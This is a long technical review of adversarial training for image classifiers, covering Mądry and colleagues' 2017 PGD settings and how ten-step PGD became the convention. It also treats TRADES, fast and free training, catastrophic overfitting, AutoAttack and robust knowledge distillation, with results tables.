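The appendix of the 2017 paper states, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient computed at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The corollary holds when there is a single worst perturbation, but it can fail when several perturbations produce the same maximum loss.

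The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. But when several perturbations tie for the worst, the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher, a co-author of the counterexample, illustrates this with the function $\max_{\delta \in [-1,1]} x\delta$, which equals |x|, where x is the weight. At x = 0 every δ gives the same value, so δ = 1 is a valid worst perturbation, and the gradient with respect to x is 1. A step against that gradient makes x negative, which increases |x|.

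This function is already at its minimum, so no step could have helped. With two weights, a tie can make the update harmful even when a better step exists. Suppose two perturbations of one image give the same loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first perturbation at a rate of 5 but raises it on the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses at a rate of 1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes a similar point that making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example gives no guarantee about the others for the same image.

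Exact ties between worst-case perturbations are probably rare in real networks, and without a tie, a small enough training step does lower the worst-case loss. Near-ties look common, however. When Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 starting points, it reached many separate maxima with almost equal loss, and a training step of ordinary size could lower the loss at one while raising it at another.

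Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines many worst perturbations to find a direction that does lower the maximum. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD-AT early in training and was more stable. But PGD-AT still gave better results for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for the update in step 4 is therefore mainly experimental. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever the group reduced the size of the weight updates.

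### The settings of 2017

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. These steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4, so the attack could not always cross the full perturbation range from −0.3 to 0.3.

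On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 brightness levels and 7 steps of 2. Later papers often credit them with a ten-step attack, but that convention came afterwards. They trained two residual networks, a "simple" one and a "wide" one with ten times as many filters in most layers. A convolutional layer's weights grow with both its input and its output width, so the wide network had roughly 100 times as many. The group trained both designs in three ways, on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, and measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images:

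| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

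### Why training on FGSM gave no protection

Networks trained on FGSM images looked almost invulnerable to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. The wide network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean ones, although an attack should not make images easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change each pixel, and the changes are simple and predictable. A network that trains on such images can learn to recognise the changes and infer the label from them. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps, presumably because a multi-step attack produces more varied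 changes.

Even without the label leak, one-step training gave little protection against multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so the attack does not use the true label. At a budget of 8, accuracy under the same one-step attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under a multi-step version of the attack, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network. Training on multi-step examples also brought no benefit, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

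FGSM training can work when the allowed perturbation is small. Mądry and colleagues explain that the loss is then often close enough to linear that one step lands near the point PGD would find.

### Small networks and wide ones

The suspicion about size was partly right. To test it on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with 2 and 4 filters and 64 fully connected units, and repeatedly doubled its size until it matched their main MNIST network. When trained against PGD, small networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

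Collapse is a reasonable solution to the min-max problem for a network that cannot do better. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it, because the output does not depend on the pixels. A small network whose output does depend on the pixels may have a higher worst-case loss.

The geometric explanation is that a robust classifier has to learn a more complicated boundary. A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points. If each point becomes a box that must lie entirely on its own side, the line may cut through some of the boxes, and the boundary has to bend around them. More filters allow more bends. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) later gave this some theoretical support by proving that adversarial training of sufficiently wide ReLU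 networks reaches a low worst-case loss on the training images, and that the required width is polynomial rather than exponential. The proof does not cover new images.

On CIFAR-10, widening the network helped it fit attacked training images, but most of that improvement did not carry over to attacked test images. Mądry and colleagues report that the average loss on attacked training images fell from 1.11 in the simple network to 0.0218 in the wide one. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true class, so the wide network fit these images almost perfectly. On test images, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.8%, only 2.1 points higher than the simple network's. Clean accuracy rose much more, from 79.4% to 87.3%. In 2020, researchers began studying the gap between training and test performance under attack, which they called robust overfitting.

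### How robust the first networks were

The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under one run of the 40-step attack used in its training, and to 91.8% under one run with 100 steps. It fell to 89.3%, the lowest figure in the group's tests, under the 100-step attack with 20 random restarts. An ordinary network of the same design scored 6.4% under FGSM alone.

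Part of this success is specific to MNIST, whose images are mostly pure black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the 3 set pixels below some brightness to zero. Such a threshold erases any small change to a black pixel. Photographs have few pixels this close to black or white, so a network for CIFAR-10 cannot rely on thresholding. The group also built thresholds and similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the attacker's budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

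On CIFAR-10 the wide network scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The group called this significant but "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The 45.8% probably slightly overstates the network's robustness, because the group reported no restarts for the PGD-20 attack. On the network that the group released for its public CIFAR-10 challenge, accuracy was nearly two points lower with ten restarts than with a single run.

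Attacks were much weaker without access to the weights. PGD-7 images made on an independently trained copy of the network reduced accuracy to 64.2%, and images made on an ordinary network reduced it only to 86.0%, slightly below the clean accuracy.

### Why researchers wanted smaller robust networks

The best network was the wide one, which took a lot of computation both to train and to run. Training it took about eight times as many passes as ordinary training, and every later classification used all its weights. A company has to train the network only once, but a phone has to run it for every picture. Goldblum and colleagues had such devices in mind in 2019, along with web servers that have no graphics processors.

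The obvious alternative to distillation was to train a small network directly against PGD, but in the 2017 experiments this lowered clean accuracy in milder cases and led to collapse in the worst. Distillation had already helped small networks learn ordinary tasks that they learned poorly alone. Goldblum and colleagues reasoned that if it also worked for robustness, one round of adversarial training could produce a teacher for many students of different designs, which would be much faster than training each student against an attack.

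Whether a teacher could help depended on why small networks did badly. If no setting of a small network's weights bends the boundary around all the boxes, a teacher can't supply one. If such a setting exists but PGD-AT with hard labels fails to find it, a teacher's soft labels might lead the student to it. The 2017 CIFAR-10 results gave some reason for hope that a small network could be nearly as robust as a large one. The simple network had about a hundredth of the wide one's weights but came within 2.1 points of its accuracy under PGD-20. On clean images it was 7.9 points behind, so a teacher had more room to improve its clean accuracy than its robustness.

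## How ten steps of 2/255 became the usual setting, 2018 to 2020

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with 7 attack steps of 2/255 and a total perturbation limit of 8/255. Within about three years, researchers commonly used 10 steps of the same size and cited the 2017 paper for them. The three extra steps change the attack only a little, but Mądry's name on a baseline in a 2020 paper is misleading, because that baseline can differ from the 2017 network in its training attack, its other training settings and the attack used to measure its robustness.

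### From seven steps to ten

In January 2019, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that used ten steps on CIFAR-10, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The budget was 0.031 and the step size 0.007, on pixel values from 0 to 1. These are about 7.9 and 1.8 brightness levels, close to the 2017 budget and step size. The paper lists the ten steps among its settings without giving a reason. An entry based on TRADES had already won a defence competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, against about 2,000 submissions.

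In January 2020, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) still called the 2017 method PGD-7, for its seven attack steps. A month later, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), the same three researchers described a 10-step attack with a step size of 2/255 as "the standard setup". They also presented one training run as a replication of the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, but measured its robustness with a 10-step attack. In July, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) also referred to "standard PGD-10" training.

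In October 2020, Pang, Yang and colleagues adopted the defaults of Rice and colleagues in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They named their test attack PGD-10 and cited the 2017 paper directly after the name. The citation is fair credit for the method, but a reader can easily assume that the ten steps also come from the 2017 paper, whose main experiments included no ten-step attack.

| Work | Training attack on CIFAR-10, in brightness levels | Main test attacks |
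|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Budget 8, 7 steps of 2 | PGD with 7 and 20 steps |
| Zhang, Xing and colleagues | Budget 7.9, 10 steps of 1.8 | PGD with 20 and 1,000 steps |
| Rice and colleagues | Budget 8, 10 steps of 2 | PGD with 10 steps |
| Pang and colleagues | Budget 8, 10 steps of 2 | PGD with 10 steps and 5 restarts, AutoAttack |

Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, also changed. Pang and colleagues noticed that Rice and colleagues reported much higher robustness for PGD-AT than the 2017 paper had, and traced part of the difference to this setting. The 2017 paper used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. When Pang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-10 with both values, the larger one raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy barely moved (86.14% against 86.07%). Since weight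 decay is separate from the attack, a higher score for a 2020 baseline is little evidence for the merits of ten steps.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES also changed what the network trains on. Zhang, Xing and colleagues begin by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into the ordinary error on clean images and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's budget of a border between classes.

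"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" uses a toy problem to show that lowering clean error can raise robust error. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true class flips every ε. A classifier that follows every flip makes no clean errors, but an attacker who can move the input by up to ε can always push it over a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Which classifier is better depends on how much weight the user puts on each error.

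PGD-AT has no setting for this choice, because its loss contains only attacked images. TRADES gives each error its own term. With q(x) for the network's probabilities on the clean image, and KL divergence as the measure of distance, the loss is

$$L_{TRADES} = -\log q_y(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises changes in the network's prediction under attack. It does not involve the true label, so it can also be computed for unlabelled images. The weight 1/λ, which many later papers write as β, controls the emphasis on robustness.

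TRADES changes the attack along with the loss. The attack searches the box for the point where the prediction differs most from the clean one, instead of raising the cross-entropy against the true label. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step. The noise is only about a quarter of a brightness level, so the attack starts almost at the centre of the box, whereas the 2017 attack starts at a random point inside it.

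On a ResNet-18, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a WideResNet-34-10 with 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the 2017 network in the same test. Part of the lead of almost ten points under attack came from stopping the TRADES run early. Rice and colleagues matched the robustness of TRADES with PGD-AT by keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training.

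### Reach and the size of a step

Each pixel value can vary over an interval 16 levels wide. Crossing it takes eight steps of 2 levels, so ten steps are enough but seven are not.

The shortfall with seven steps is small. Suppose every step raises a pixel towards +8. Seven steps get it there from any start at −6 or higher, and a uniform random start is below −6 only one time in eight. Pixels that start below −6 end one level short of +8 on average. The extra steps probably help more when the sign of the gradient flips partway, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

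In general, K steps of size α can cross the interval only if Kα is at least 2ε. A common rule of thumb adds a quarter to this minimum:

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{K}$$

With a budget of 8, the rule gives a step of exactly 2 for ten steps, about 2.9 for seven and 1 for twenty. An attack that starts at the centre of the box, as TRADES does, can get to an edge with half the total step length, though it then has less room to correct mistakes.

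Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into trouble because their steps were too short. Their data were tabular: they attacked small networks that classify web addresses and network traffic, not images, after scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1. In an earlier paper they had found that ten-step PGD did less damage than one-step FGSM, which should not happen to an attack that refines FGSM. To find out why, they varied the step size and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. On their network-traffic dataset, UNSW-NB15, the results were as follows, with a lower average meaning a stronger attack:

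| Attack | Step size | Farthest ten steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the whole budget | | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05, the same range in which ten steps became enough to reach the edge of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the effect differently, but they mistakenly treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30 instead of 0.10. They also call the effect specific to normalised tabular data. The measurements cover only tabular data, but the same arithmetic would hold for pixels. They recommend a step size of ε/K, which lets a feature reach the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction.

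### Measured effects of the settings

A larger budget makes the task harder and lowers clean accuracy. When Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a one-step attack, raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 60.90% to 55.45%. Robust accuracy, measured at the training budget, fell from 43.43% to 30.18%.

Rounding the perturbation budget also has a small effect on measured robustness. Some papers train and test at 0.031 and others at 8/255, which is 0.0314. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES at both values, using five combinations of other settings. AutoAttack accuracy was 0.3 to 0.8 points lower at 8/255 in four of them and 0.3 points higher in the fifth. Competing methods in published tables often differ by similar amounts, so results at the two budgets are not strictly comparable.

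The best evidence on step size comes from attacks on networks that were already trained. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked 43 models with fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The attack with momentum and a step of ε/4 was most often the strongest. At ε = 8/255 that step is 2/255, which supports the usual choice, at least for attacks much longer than ten steps.

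Adding steps to a test attack soon makes little difference. Zhang, Xing and colleagues attacked their TRADES network with 20 steps and then with 1,000, and accuracy fell from 56.61% to 56.43%. In training, the difference between one step and several is much clearer than that between seven and ten. Wong and colleagues got 50.69% robust accuracy from a small residual network trained with 7 steps, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.48% from training with 10. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the three extra steps helped much.

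### The cost, and two cheaper methods

Ten-step training takes 11 forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with 8 for the 2017 setting and 1 for ordinary training. TRADES needs slightly more because each update also uses the clean image.

Wong and colleagues ran the public 2017 training code on a single graphics card, which took 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days. With ten steps, the same run would take about 4.7 days. The largest recent runs use far more computation. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, cite a CIFAR-10 run on 300 million distinct images that used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

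One way to save is to make each pass do two jobs. "Free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, relies on the fact that a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
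3. Move the perturbation by a full FGSM step and clip it to the budget.
4. Update the weights with the other gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, for example 8 times in all, then take the next batch.

To keep total computation equal to that of ordinary training, the method makes one-eighth as many passes over the data. In Wong and colleagues' timings, one pass over the training set took 13.08 seconds with Free training and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7, matching the ratio of 8 expected from the number of forward-backward passes.

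Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM, which had failed as a training attack in 2017, and added a random start. Their "fast" adversarial training picks a random point in the box, takes one step of 10 levels and clips the result to the budget of 8. It needs two passes per update. They combined it with two general techniques for speeding up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and arithmetic at lower precision. They applied the same techniques to the other methods and tested every network with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts:

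| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| FGSM, no random start, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

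"Fast is better than free" concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but its results support a more modest claim. One-step training matched the 45.8% robust accuracy of the 2017 network, though with a different network and under a stronger test. PGD-7 with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher. The gap was wider when Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with each method. Under AutoAttack, fast one-step training scored 44.06%, Free training 45.66% and ten-step PGD-AT 52.19%. PGD-AT also trained for far more epochs, so the training attack may not explain the whole gap.

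The robustness that fast training gives is real. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues checked small networks at a budget of 0.1 with Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, which does not rely on gradients. The solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, robust accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%, often within a single epoch. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, which barely falls. Someone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would think the network had suddenly become very robust. The FGSM-trained networks of 2017 had already shown the same pattern. Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, which is the slow loss of robustness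 late in multi-step training.

A random start delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) the collapse came at epoch 20 without a random start and at epoch 70 with one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start also fails at larger budgets.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps FGSM training. Wong and colleagues thought it made the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM changes every pixel by either 0 or the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a modified PGD-10, which reached 50.64% against 50.48% for the usual version, and concluded that variety is not crucial. They argue that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter, and that the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, as FGSM assumes.

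The step sizes in the table fit their account. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, the clipped perturbation is about 18% shorter than a full FGSM perturbation, and with a step of 10 it is about 11% shorter. Training collapsed with a step of 16, which moves every pixel to the edge of the budget regardless of its random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) emphasizes recovery from collapse. In its experiments, fast training with a random start collapsed after around 15,000 batches. FGSM without a random start still produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Both explanations may be partly right, since a nearly linear loss makes a collapse less likely and a few batches of PGD training repair one.

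### SORA and the adaptive training step

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a collapsed network trained at a budget of 8 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was high at 6 levels but dropped sharply at 2. When the steps went against the gradient's sign, accuracy was high at 2 levels and dropped at 6. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular lengths, but nearby lengths still fooled it. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that are large and always the same size.

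The warning signal PertAlign compares two gradients with respect to the pixels, one at the random starting point and one at the attacked image. If the loss is nearly linear between the two points, the gradients point in nearly the same direction and their cosine similarity is close to 1. If the loss bends sharply, the similarity falls. Training already computes the first gradient, and the second comes from extending the backward pass for the weight update by one layer, so the signal adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

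SORA uses a related measurement to set the step size. Let p be the sign of the first gradient g, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The ratio

$$\frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

equals 1 if the slope in the direction of the attack has not changed, and is lower if the slope has flattened. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the longest step for the next batch to $\alpha_0/(1-v)$, up to a fixed cap, where $\alpha_0$ is a base step size. The formula follows from treating the loss as a parabola. If the slope loses a fifth of its steepness over a distance $\alpha_0$, it will reach zero, the top of the parabola, at five times that distance. SORA then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this maximum, so the network never sees one fixed length.

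Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse using the same settings across datasets and network designs. This matters because SORA is meant to save computation, and searching for new settings on every dataset can take as much computation as the method saves.

### Weaker attacks on purpose

Free and fast training use weak attacks to save time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used them in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* because they thought a full attack could be too strong to learn from. Ten steps of PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary, in among images of another class. The network then has to fit classes that are mixed together, which lowers clean accuracy.

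Friendly adversarial training looks for an example that the network misclassifies by only a small margin, rather than the one with the highest loss. In practice it runs PGD for up to K steps and stops τ steps after the image is first misclassified. With τ = 0 it stops as soon as the image is misclassified, and with τ = K it is ordinary PGD. An image that the network still classifies correctly gets all K steps. Early in training most images are misclassified after a few steps, so the attacks are short and take little compute, and they get longer as the network improves.

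Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that robustness need not cost clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 with three schedules for raising τ during training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten-step attack | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
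| τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. Robust accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD-10, small enough to ignore, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The ten-step test therefore missed most of the loss, though the gain in clean accuracy may still justify it for some uses.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers were testing their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves, often badly. Its four attacks need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size, called APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes for up to 5,000 queries. It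 uses no gradients, so it can expose a network that seems robust only because its gradients are masked.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16 levels at the usual budget and wide enough to cross the whole box at once. It runs for 100 steps and pauses at fixed checkpoints, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
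- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the best point it has found so far. It explores the box with long steps early on, then climbs the nearest peak with shorter ones. Shrinking the step also keeps the attack from bouncing endlessly over a peak, which can happen with a fixed step.

The new loss is meant for networks whose very large logits mask the gradient of cross-entropy, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) does not depend on the scale of the logits:

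$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is −0.4, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive when another class has a larger logit than the true class.

The best fixed-step attack on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84% across the 43 models. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. Changing the loss mattered far more than changing the step size, although the average includes several defences that masked their gradients.

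Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and 13 models lost more than 10 points. Some of those defences were broken. PGD-trained networks lost less. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 went from 53.58% under PGD-10 to 48.51% under AutoAttack, and a WideResNet-34-10 went from 56.60% to 52.19%. The WideResNet lost slightly less when trained with TRADES, going from 57.41% to 53.83% with the same weight decay and budget. PGD-10 is thus likely to overstate the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network by 4 or 5 points, even with five restarts.

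## The first students of adversarially trained teachers, 2019

Distilling a robust teacher on clean images would save the most computation, because only the teacher would need PGD training. Goldblum and colleagues tried this in 2019. Students of one teacher inherited most of its robustness, but students of others inherited very little, so the researchers began attacking the students during distillation as well. This made the students much more robust but eliminated the savings in computation.

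### Distillation on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues expected an adversarially trained teacher to give better probabilities for attacked images than an ordinary one. They trained each student for 200 epochs to match a teacher's soft labels on clean images, with no term for the true label. The temperature was 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. They then measured the robust accuracy of teachers and students under a 20-step PGD attack:

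| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher robust | Student | Student clean | Student robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, PGD-AT | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
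| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, PGD-AT | 59.90% | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The MobileNetV2 student of the robust ResNet-18 has about a fifth of its teacher's parameters, yet its robust accuracy was only 6.3 points lower. The WideResNet trained with PGD-AT was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student's robust accuracy was only 5.46%. On CIFAR-100 the student gained almost no robustness from its teacher and did badly even on clean images.

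The students' clean accuracy suggests what went wrong. The students of the robust ResNet-18 were within half a point of their teacher. The student of the PGD-AT WideResNet beat its teacher by 8 points, so it had not copied the teacher faithfully, although the teacher's output was its only training signal. The WideResNet's predictions on the training images were probably so confident that its soft labels carried little information beyond the true classes, and the student learned much as it would have in ordinary training. Researchers studied this failure in detail only in 2025 and 2026.

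Adding the true label to the loss had a similar effect. With 1% of the weight on true labels, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 teacher's MobileNetV2 student fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. With 5%, it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. The temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and stayed between 38.2% and 38.7% at temperatures from 10 to 100. Random crops and flips raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, presumably because the student sees the teacher's behaviour at more points.

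### Why agreement on clean images is not enough

Training a student to match its teacher on a clean image constrains the student's output at that image, but not directly how fast the output changes nearby, which is what an attacker exploits. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST. A robust teacher and its student both classified an image as a 3, with similarly high confidence. Within a budget of 0.1, the researchers found an altered copy that the teacher still classified as a 3 but the student classified as an 8.

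In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) compared the gradients of the teacher's and student's losses with respect to the pixels. The teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, and the students were MobileNetV2 networks. The average distance between the two gradients was 4.10 for a network trained without the teacher, 1.96 for a student distilled on clean images, and 0.57 for a student distilled with the attack-based method that Goldblum and colleagues developed next. Clean distillation brings the student closer to the teacher around each image, but not as close as the attack-based method does.

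Shao and colleagues therefore added the distance between the gradients to the distillation loss, still using only clean images. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 5.97% to 17.81%, and clean accuracy rose from 92.56% to 93.03%. The starting robust accuracy was so low partly because they gave the true labels half the weight. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.003 (less than one brightness level), a robust ResNet-50 teacher scored 59.4%, a ResNet-18 distilled from it on clean images scored 1.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 2.0%.

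The 38.21% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues measured for the MobileNetV2 student of the robust ResNet-18 may also be too high. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022), Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati repeated the clean-image experiment and at first saw similar robustness. Robust accuracy dropped sharply when they divided the student's logits by 30 before computing the attack's gradient, so some of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. Carlini and Wagner had used the same step to break defensive distillation. However, Vaishnavi and colleagues had also trained their teachers at a temperature of 30, which enlarges the logits. Goldblum and colleagues describe their teachers as trained in the usual way, so the masking may have been weaker in the students they trained.

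### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues then combined distillation with PGD training in a method they call adversarially robust distillation (ARD). The student has to give the teacher's answer for the clean image even when an attacker has altered the student's copy of it:

$$L_{ARD} = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x) \,\|\, q^{(T)}(x')\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(-\log q_y^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

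Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, x is the clean image and x′ is the attacked one. The weight λ, which the ARD paper writes as α, is 1 in most of the experiments, so the true-label term disappears. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and their true labels.
2. Run ten steps of PGD against the student, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and a random start. The attack raises the student's cross-entropy against the true label.
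3. Get the teacher's logits for the clean images and turn them into soft labels at temperature T.
4. Compare the student's output on the attacked images with these soft labels.
5. Update the student's weights and discard the attacked images.

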